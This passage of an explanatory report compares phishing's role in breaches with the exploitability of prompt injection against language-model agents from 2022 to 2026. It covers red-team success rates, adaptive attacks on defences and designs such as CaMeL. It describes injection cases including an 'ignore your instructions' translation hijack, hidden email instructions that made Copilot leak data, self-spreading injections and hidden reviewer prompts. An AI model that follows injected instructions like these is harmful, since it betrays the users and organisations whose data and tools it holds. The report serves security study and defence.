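Exploitation's share of breaches may have risen partly because of how Verizon gathers its data. For the 2026 edition, it collected more cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns and ransomware activity. One exploited flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of these victims at once, while a phishing breach more often involves one organisation.

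Phishing may also have started some of the breaches counted as credential abuse. According to Verizon, investigators often don't know how an attacker got a valid password. It may have come from a phishing page, an older breach or an infostealer, which is malware that copies saved logins. If every case of credential abuse in the 2026 edition had started with unnoticed phishing, phishing's share would be 29 percent instead of 16. The true share must be well below 29 percent because infostealers are common, but nobody knows how far below.

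The trade in stolen access makes it harder to trace how a breach began. Brokers break into companies and sell the access to others, typically for about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Verizon found that 73 percent of a set of ransomware victims had had credentials leaked or stolen within the year. For half of those victims, this happened in the 95 days before the gang named them. Some of these leaks were probably unrelated to the attacks, since even small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year.

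AI has not visibly increased phishing's share of breaches. Verizon examined data from Anthropic on 793 malicious users of Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44 percent of the initial access techniques they sought help with, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32 percent. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced attackers write better without making their emails more successful. But Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, so they don't cover any changes in 2026.

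### Does staff training work?

Companies often test their staff with simulated phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Reported click rates have fallen. The average was 11 percent in 2014 and 4 percent in the 2018 edition, and Verizon reported 3 percent in 2019. In the 2026 edition, the median for email simulations is 1.4 percent. But the data come largely from companies that sell such tests, and the rate depends heavily on how convincing the emails are.

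Controlled experiments give less reason for optimism. Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues reported in 2025 on an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email made a far bigger difference, as fewer than 2 percent clicked on a request to update an Outlook password but about 31 percent fell for a supposed change to the holiday policy.

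One reason was that people barely read the lessons, spending a minute or less on the training page in more than three quarters of cases. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Two other large field experiments had similar results. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun of ETH Zurich followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months and reported in 2022 that lessons given after an employee clicked did not make people more resistant, and may have made them less so. In 2025 Andrew Rozema and James Davis tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company and found no significant effect of training on clicking or reporting. Harder emails roughly doubled the click rate, from 7 to 15 percent. These experiments mostly tested extra lessons for people who had already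 heard of phishing, so they don't show that training is useless for someone who hasn't.

Even a large improvement in click rates may not protect an organisation. If 100 employees receive an email and each has an 11 percent chance of clicking, someone almost certainly will. At 1.4 percent, the chance that at least one person clicks is still

1 − 0.986^100 = 76 percent

This assumes that employees decide independently. If they don't, the exact number may be different, but the attacker still needs to fool only one of them and can try again after a failed attempt.

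Training staff to report suspicious emails may be more useful than training them never to click. The ETH Zurich researchers found that employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, quickly and accurately enough to help the company detect new campaigns. Verizon found in 2018 that the first click typically came after 16 minutes and the first report after 28, so a report often comes too late for the first victim but in time for others. However, people reported only 17 percent of simulated campaigns at the time.

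### What filters and better sign-in achieve

Filters stop most phishing before anyone sees it. Google said in 2020 that Gmail blocked more than 100 million phishing emails a day and caught over 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware combined. If that rate held for phishing alone, about 100,000 phishing emails would get through every day.

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have also required bulk senders to prove that their emails come from the domain they claim. Google reported 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. The requirement makes it harder to forge a bank's real domain, but attackers can register a similar-looking domain and authenticate that.

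Some email attacks contain little for a filter to inspect. Of the emails that security systems blocked in the 2026 data, 80 percent were plain phishing and 10 percent carried malware. Another 5 percent were meant to get the recipient to phone the attacker, which requires no link or attachment.

Because people will sometimes be fooled, better sign-in methods are designed to make the stolen information useless. A code sent by text message does this only partly, because a fake website can collect the password and then the code, and pass both to the real website within seconds. In research that Google published in 2019, text message codes stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks on accounts but only 76 percent of targeted ones. Security keys, small devices that plug into a computer, stopped all attacks of both kinds.

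Passkeys bring the same protection to ordinary phones and laptops. When a user creates one, the device generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the website. At each login, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The device uses each key only for the website address it was created for. If a fake site's address differs by even one letter, the device has no key for it, and the user has no password or code to hand over.

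This comes close to a root fix for password theft. In July 2022 attackers texted at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare a link to a fake login page. Three typed in their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare required security keys. A similar attack at about the same time breached the communications company Twilio.

Passkeys don't stop a clerk from paying a false invoice or a user from installing malware. They also offer less protection if a website still accepts a password as a fallback, because an attacker can phish for the password instead. Infostealers can copy the session cookie that keeps a user logged in, which lets an attacker skip the login.

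Google said in late 2024 that more than 800 million of its accounts used passkeys, and Microsoft reported in May 2025 that its users were creating nearly a million a day. These figures don't show how many accounts have stopped accepting passwords. Many companies haven't finished introducing older protections. Verizon found that 37 percent of organisations in one dataset had at least one administrator account on a cloud infrastructure service with multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) switched off. The figure for the data storage company Snowflake was 14 percent, which Verizon attributes to a well-known wave of thefts from its customers.

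### Attackers switch methods

Phishing websites became more common as exploit kits declined. Exploit kits, which criminals often used in the early 2010s, were web pages that tried a series of known browser flaws on every visitor and installed malware if one worked. Automatic updates and sandboxing made this harder, browsers dropped the much-exploited Flash plug-in, and Angler, a leading kit, disappeared around the time of arrests in Russia in 2016. Safer browsers reduced these attacks, but criminals could still ask people for their passwords. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous websites, once listed more malware sites than phishing sites. By early 2021 it listed more than two million phishing sites and fewer than 30,000 malware sites.

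Exploitation has since become common again, in a different form. At most 6 percent of breaches in the 2019 edition involved an exploited vulnerability at any stage, compared with 32 percent in 2026. These numbers fit Verizon's description of hackers shifting "from tricking people to exploiting systems", but they don't show that better phishing defences caused the shift. Attackers may just have found more unpatched servers and remote access devices reachable from the internet.

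Email is still the most common route for social attacks, but 41 percent of breaches in Verizon's social engineering category now involve other routes, such as phone calls, text messages or social media. The median large organisation detected 48 text message phishing campaigns a year on the phones it manages, but it can't see those that arrive on employees' private phones.

Verizon says on its website that attackers are moving to phones because people have become better at spotting phishing emails. The median click rate in phone-based tests was about 2 percent, some 40 percent higher than for email, but this is thin evidence because Verizon had only 35 such tests, compared with 8,395 for email. Arun Vishwanath, a researcher who contributed to the 2019 chapter, points to other reasons phones may work well for attackers. Small screens hide the details people need to check a message, and people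 often answer while walking or talking.

Some newer tricks avoid links and attachments. In one scheme Verizon describes, attackers sign an employee up for so many mailing lists that the inbox becomes unusable. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then offers assistance over Microsoft Teams and asks for access to the employee's screen. The attacker uses remote control software the company already allows, so security tools detect no malicious program.

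Attackers also succeed by calling the help desk and posing as employees. In April 2025, attackers got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Its chairman later told Parliament that they had used a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. The attack disrupted online sales and stock tracking for weeks and cost the company an estimated £300 million.

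## How exploitable has prompt injection been from 2022 to 2026?

In 2022, a single sentence was often enough to hijack an application built on a language model. By late 2026, the best models resisted more than 99 percent of prompt injections in some tests, but attackers still succeeded fairly often in others. Nobody has run the same test over the whole period, so the results on prompt injection's persistence cover only short periods and can't be combined into a single curve.

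### From pranks to a security problem

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed on Twitter that OpenAI's GPT-3 model would abandon a translation task if the text it was translating told it to ignore its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison soon named the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection. Twitter users also took over a bot that promoted remote work and got it to claim responsibility for the 1986 Challenger disaster. The security company Preamble later said it had privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022.

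Early attacks were mostly pranks because the applications could do little except write text. Then developers connected models to search engines, mailboxes and files. In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and showed that hidden text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open. By 2025 companies were selling agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as buying things on websites or answering emails, so a successful injection could cost someone money.

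In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, published success rates for prompt injection attacks on agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already known worked 11 percent of the time, while the best new attack the testers developed against that model worked 81 percent of the time. A low success rate can therefore mean either that a model is robust or that little effort has gone into attacking it.

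### First place in every edition of OWASP's list

OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its original Top 10 for language model applications (August 2023), in a revision that October, and in the 2025 edition (November 2024). It was still first in October 2026, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents. Its first entry is hijacking an agent's goal, which attackers can often do by prompt injection.

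This unbroken run is weak evidence of how common successful attacks are. The list relies heavily on expert judgement, and a risk that starts in first place cannot rise. The ranking also takes damage into account. Applications gained access to more data and tools over these years, so the risk could have stayed the same or grown even if each attempt became less likely to work.

### What the developers' own tests show

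AI developers publish a system card describing the tests and safeguards for each major model. The table groups attack success rates from these cards by test and lists each developer's models in order of release. "Adapts" means the attacker could change an attack after seeing how the model responded.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacker adapts? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect | GPT-5.6 Sol | average per attempt | probably | 3.77% |
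| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect | GPT-6 Astra | average per attempt | probably | 0.21% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect | GPT-6 Sol (October) | average per attempt | probably | 2.87% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | no | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | no | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | no | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 | no | 2.6% |
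| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | no | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's coding test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | yes | 2.09% |
| Anthropic's coding test | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | yes | 0.41% |
| Anthropic's test of graphical computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | yes | 17.8% |
| Anthropic's test of graphical computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | yes | 78.6% |

The first three rows come from tests with GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Astra is derived from the 99.79 percent robustness reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes October updates to two smaller models. Cross reports that the updated GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks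 and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. GPT-6.2, whose card OpenAI published in November, has since succeeded all of these models.

Gray Swan is a security company whose benchmark uses attacks that people devised in its public contests. OpenAI describes a set of 1,810 such attacks from early 2026, and counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts works. The Claude figures are from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the coding figures are from Digital Applied (2026), a web agency that read Anthropic's card for Fable 5. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The two success rates in the table are for the model without extra safeguards. With those safeguards, attackers still succeeded in 57.1 percent of cases within 200 attempts.

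Attack success rates fell between successive models tested on the same benchmark, with one exception among OpenAI's smaller models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate fell by about two thirds both from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. This benchmark is the closest thing to a common scale, because both developers used it with 15 attempts. But OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, and Anthropic may have used a different setup, so the gap between 8.5 and 2.0 percent doesn't reliably measure the difference between the two companies.

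Browser agents have the longest record of test results. In August 2025 Anthropic tried 123 attacks on an early version of Claude for the Chrome browser, and 23.6 percent worked without its new defences and 11.2 percent with them. In November it reported a success rate of about 1 percent against Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that no attack worked against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The tests became harder, so the improvement is probably real. Still, even if the scenarios represent real attacks well, no successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

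### Why the figures don't form one line

Attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely between tests. TechRepublic gives about 0.05 percent for direct attacks by GPT-Red and 3.77 percent for indirect ones. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, summarises two older OpenAI tests, on which the model scored 1.000 for attacks through connected services and 0.910 for attacks while it was operating other software. If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, the success rates are 0 and 9 percent. Gray Swan's rate is 27 percent. A single curve could therefore show the model as anything from secure to badly exposed, depending on the rate chosen.

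The reported rates differ partly because they use different units. One is an average of 3.77 percent per attempt, and another is a 27 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the second would correspond to about 2.1 percent per attempt, which is lower than the GPT-Red figure.

Test results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections generated by GPT-Red, and writes that this made the model highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. It used the same approach for Astra. A test that uses GPT-Red may therefore partly measure how well a model has learned to handle that attacker. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the attackers' success rate fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark (3.5-fold when converted to rates per attempt, as above). Astra did become more robust against attacks from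 outside OpenAI, but by less than the 99.79 percent figure suggests.

Resisting GPT-Red still has some value, because it is a strong attacker. The Decoder reports that it found a successful attack in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

The results for Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in both generations, are harder to explain. TechRepublic reported in August that 2.94 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, but the October rate for GPT-6 Luna was 4.20 percent (given as 95.80 percent robustness). Yet in September OpenAI had described GPT-6 Luna as substantially more robust than its predecessor. The October version may have been less robust than the September one, or OpenAI may have made the attacks harder. In Anthropic's coding results, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts against Opus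 4.6, but 2.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. Stronger attacks seem a likelier explanation for this than a worse model.

Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped the two older tests in September because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to be informative. This is sensible, but a trend line through the headline figures would jump upward at each new test, for reasons unrelated to the models. And if a developer drops a test before anyone has broken the newest model on it, readers may remember the vulnerability class as solved.

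In the most demanding published test of a product, no attack succeeded. The product was "dots", agents based on Astra that work continuously and read incoming messages, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. In one experiment, run 100 times, GPT-Red wrote 166 of the 500 emails that each agent received, and none of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In another, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email after seeing the agent's responses. It failed in all 2,638 attempts, even though it had information that a real attacker would normally lack, such as the agent's policy for asking the user's permission.

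If those attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.11 percent. But they came from only 100 chains of related emails, and no successes in 100 chains is compatible with success in up to about 3 percent of chains. Although the automated attacker never succeeded, human testers did find weaknesses. OpenAI changed the permission policy in response and launched the product with some known vulnerabilities remaining, arguing that attackers would typically need a lot of preparation and either very permissive users or advanced techniques.

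### What 97.13 percent means for a persistent attacker

Suppose that 2.87 percent of indirect attacks succeed, as in OpenAI's October test of GPT-6 Sol, and that every attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9713^n

For 24 attempts this gives

1 − 0.9713^24 = 50 percent

and for 100 attempts

1 − 0.9713^100 = 95 percent

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who sends a phishing email to 100 employees. An agent that reads a few hundred web pages a day could encounter 24 malicious ones fairly soon if attackers planted them. At Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, the attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

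Attempts against a language model are rarely independent, though. An average of 2.87 percent could mean that attacks succeed 57.4 percent of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never in the other nineteen:

0.05 × 0.574 = 0.0287

An attacker facing a randomly chosen scenario would then have about a 5 percent chance of success after either 24 or 100 attempts. Real models are presumably somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts.

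For Opus 4.6, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78 percent after about eight attempts, but reaching that level took 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, and repeating a failed attack evidently adds less than it would if attempts were independent.

The formula can also understate the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts, and can practise on a private copy of the product before sending anything to a victim. The 2.87 percent would then apply to the practice attempts, and the victim would receive an attack that had already worked.

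An injection that works on one customer's agent also has a good chance of working on another's, because many customers use exactly the same model. With phishing, by contrast, one employee may fall for an email that a colleague spots. A rare successful injection is therefore more valuable to an attacker than the average success rate implies. But the developer can also train the model against an attack it learns of, or block the attack for everyone, and there is no real equivalent for employees.

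### Demonstrations on deployed systems

A model can resist most injections in a test and still be part of a vulnerable product, because the damage depends on what the surrounding software lets it do. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the Israeli company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions, sending confidential data outside the company. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click a link.

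EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before disclosure and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak persisted for much less time after its fix than Log4Shell did, because customers had nothing to install. The fix closed one route by which data could leave, but the model still had no boundary between commands and data.

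Browser agents gave attackers many more places to put instructions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers soon manipulated it with a few words hidden in a Google document or in a link on the clipboard. In December, OpenAI said that some attacks on such browsers would likely persist.

The contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark tested a more worrying version of the attack, in which participants had to hijack a tool-using agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), of Gray Swan, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on agents running 13 leading models and succeeded against every model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes from Britain and the US helped design the contest. Prizes attract skilled people who try far more often than most criminals would, so the results show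 what is possible rather than what is common, but they do suggest that some victims of a real attack would never find out.

OpenAI published its work on GPT-Red in July 2026. GPT-Red got an AI system running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to change prices and cancel other customers' orders, The Decoder reports. According to Cross, OpenAI's testers also found injections that copied themselves in simulated workplaces. A hijacked agent pursued the attacker's goal and put the same instructions into its emails, files and chat posts, where other agents might read them. Email worms spread in a similar way around 2000, but they usually needed a person to open an attachment.

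In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws of a different kind in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. They allowed a prompt injection to run unauthorised code through the software that connects the model to its tools. Programmers can fix such flaws completely, as they would any ordinary vulnerability. Prompt injection may therefore stop being dangerous in a particular product well before models stop following injected instructions, if developers prevent a hijacked model from reaching anything valuable. It can also become more dangerous, even when the model is fairly robust, if a developer gives the model access to more systems.

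### What attackers have done so far

Demonstrations of prompt injection greatly outnumber confirmed attacks with known victims. One of the clearest criminal cases concerns Cline, an AI coding assistant. In February 2026 a security researcher disclosed that an outsider could hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's incoming bug reports. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another AI agent on users' computers. About 4,000 people or systems downloaded it in the roughly eight hours before the developers withdrew it. The attacker probably got the credential by the method the researcher had described. The agent it installed wasn't malicious in itself, and no one has published an estimate of losses.

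Most known use outside laboratories has been less dramatic. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden instructions in 17 academic papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most of the instructions told AI reviewers to give a favourable opinion. In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies over 60 days. These prompts sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI, and told the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Both groups were trying to influence an AI's judgement in their favour rather than steal data, which is tempting for people who would never break into a computer.

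Google searched an archive of public web pages and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had increased by about a third between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the malicious attempts were crude, and many of the other injections were jokes or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. The count measures attempts, not whether they succeeded. It also leaves out emails, private documents and anything attackers show only to AI agents, so it probably understates what attackers are trying.

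Estimates of the financial damage are weaker still. Cross cites IBM for an average cost of $5.89 million per prompt injection breach, but doesn't name any breach included in that average. The one large theft in the article, $40 million from the cryptocurrency company Step Finance in January 2026, involved no AI agent. By comparison, researchers could count the organisations affected by the MOVEit attack.

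There are several possible reasons for the small number of known losses. Models may already resist the kind of attack ordinary criminals try. Criminals may also not need prompt injection while stolen passwords, unpatched servers and phone calls to the help desk still work. Or investigators may miss it, since a hijacked agent uses its owner's access and can leave records that look like normal work. Breach reports such as Verizon's were also designed around older attack methods, so a case in which an agent reads a malicious email and sends out files could be recorded as phishing, misuse of credentials or an unknown cause.

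The number of incidents is a poor measure of how exploitable deployed systems are. Criminals had a reliable way to make money from phishing long before 2022, and they only have to repeat it. To profit from prompt injection, an attacker has to find an agent that reads outside content, has access to something valuable and can send it somewhere. Few organisations ran such agents in 2023, and many more did by 2026. The low loss figures from the early years therefore come from a time when attackers could steal much less this way.

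## Is there a fix for prompt injection yet?

Prompt injection has a fix for applications that can decide what to do before reading any outside text. Developers can then stop injected instructions from adding new actions, though the system will fail at some tasks it could otherwise do. Nobody has found a comparable fix for general agents, which decide what to do partly based on what they read. So far, then, we can measure how long prompt injection persists after a known fix only in the narrower applications.

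### Why the boundary is missing

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed because language models have no boundary between instructions and data. A developer can label an email as data, but the label is just more text, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to a confused deputy attack rather than treat it as a form of code injection. In a confused deputy attack, someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. For example, if a company's printing program can write to any file, an employee without access to the payroll file could overwrite it by asking the program to save a log under that file's name. Programmers can fix this by making the program check the employee's rights instead of its own. But David C argues that a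 language model is "inherently confusable", because nothing in it reliably separates one party's request from another's.

He advises developers to assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use every tool the model has. They should limit those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model. They should also watch for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries before an injection works. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

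By this argument, a model can't be guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but it might still fail only rarely. People have no built-in boundary between instructions and data either, yet few recruiters would obey an order hidden in a CV. Training can make successful attacks rare, as OpenAI's tests of its dots agents suggest. But this training is a mitigation rather than a root fix, because a better attack can still exploit the same underlying mistake.

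### Marking text, training models and detecting attacks

Some defences try to make the model behave as if the boundary existed. Developers can mark outside text with special characters or repeat the user's request after it. They can train the model to rank instructions, so that the user's request outweighs anything in an email. They can also add a detector, usually a smaller model that screens text for injections.

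Most of these defences looked excellent in their inventors' tests, but those tests mainly used attacks written in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Their programs wrote candidate attacks, scored them and improved the best ones, and more than 500 people attacked defended systems in an online contest. Two of the defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. The table gives the automated attacks' results for nine of the other ten.

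| Defence | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks outside text | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| StruQ | trains the model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detect injections | above 90% |
| PIGuard | detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | repeats the task without the user's request and compares the actions | 76% |

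Ready-made attacks had succeeded 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. The success rate against MELON rose from 76 to 95 percent when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The rates aren't comparable between defences, because each test followed the setup in the original paper. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

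These are close to worst cases. The attackers could keep trying, and against the detectors they saw a confidence score that a real product would probably hide. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, a program that was told only whether each attack had worked and had six rounds to improve it. Against an agent based on the small model GPT-4o-mini, the program raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0 to 28 percent. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate reached only 4.6 percent. A detector can evidently stop many attackers, but a perfect score against old attacks is poor evidence that it will stop a determined one.

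In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that catching 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the 1 percent that gets through. This is a good objection to relying on a detector alone, but it has less force if the agent behind the detector can't do much harm.

### Does training on more attacks help?

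Developers commonly use an automated attacker to find injections that work and then train the model to resist them, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't always produce a safer model. They ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. They trained a copy of the model on each collection and then tried three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. The most effective kind hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5 percent of tasks and the other copy in 27.5 percent.

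He and his colleagues think repetition is part of the reason. An attack program that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can score well by rewording it thousands of times. A model trained on the results learns to resist that trick but may remain vulnerable to others. When they rewarded the attack program for finding new kinds of trick and also improved the training method, persistent attackers succeeded in at most 10 percent of the test tasks.

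The finding that more attacks made agents easier to hijack rests on a small test, though. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that there were only 40 test tasks, so the two rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. The researchers ran three more comparisons using another model and another training method. The larger collection of attacks led to one and two more hijacked tasks in two of these comparisons, and one fewer in the third. The collections also came from different attack programs, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

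According to Zorz, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on the untrained Qwen model, so training on either collection of attacks still made that model much safer. However, with one training method, the share of ordinary tasks that the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed fell from 40 to about 16 percent, even with no attack present.

### How CaMeL handles an email

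Another approach restricts the software around the model, on the assumption that attackers can fool the model itself. The best-known design is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model has tools but never reads outside text, which goes instead to a quarantined model with no tools.

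Willison explains CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
message = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
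```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted, since anyone could have written it.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which may return only something in the form of an email address.
3. It tags the address as untrusted too, because the address came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, it checks the tags against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out, and otherwise the assistant asks the user first.

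Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to an attacker. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the program has no step for forwarding mail. The quarantined model reads it but can't send anything. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which would have worked in Willison's original design. That might not matter for a reminder, but it would if Bob had asked for a confidential document. CaMeL's tags are meant to catch this substitution.

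The guarantee is that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions are possible. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new branches. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal model of such agents and proves a related result, that changing data labelled as untrusted can't change any value the program treats as trusted.

CaMeL doesn't protect the user from false information. If an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a summary of it probably will too. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and a policy that trusts too many addresses lets the attacker's through. Strict policies make the assistant ask for approval so often that people may start agreeing to everything. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, acknowledges these problems and says that CaMeL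 doesn't fully solve prompt injection.

### What CaMeL costs

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Ma and colleagues later compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models they tested, it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

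*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which one agent passes parts of a job to others. Each model and setup was tested on 949 attacked tasks. The table gives the attack success rates, including for multi-CaMeL, the paper's extension of CaMeL to such teams.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
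| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show how much CaMeL protects it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might still work. With newer models, the main reason to use CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

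On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output. They ran these tests without any policies on data, so the measured reduction doesn't account for actions a policy would block or the time users would spend approving them.

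The few attacks that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent in charge received a summary that still contained this instruction and pasted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as the user's instructions and planned an extra email to the attacker.

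The agent in charge joined data to a command, which is the same mistake that causes SQL injection. Multi-CaMeL's fix resembles a parameterised query. Each agent passes instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel.

### Simpler designs for narrow tasks

Developers can get some of this protection without a special interpreter by restricting what an agent is used for. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this rule.

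| Design | How it works | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
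| Dual model | Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model | Corrupt a value, such as an address |
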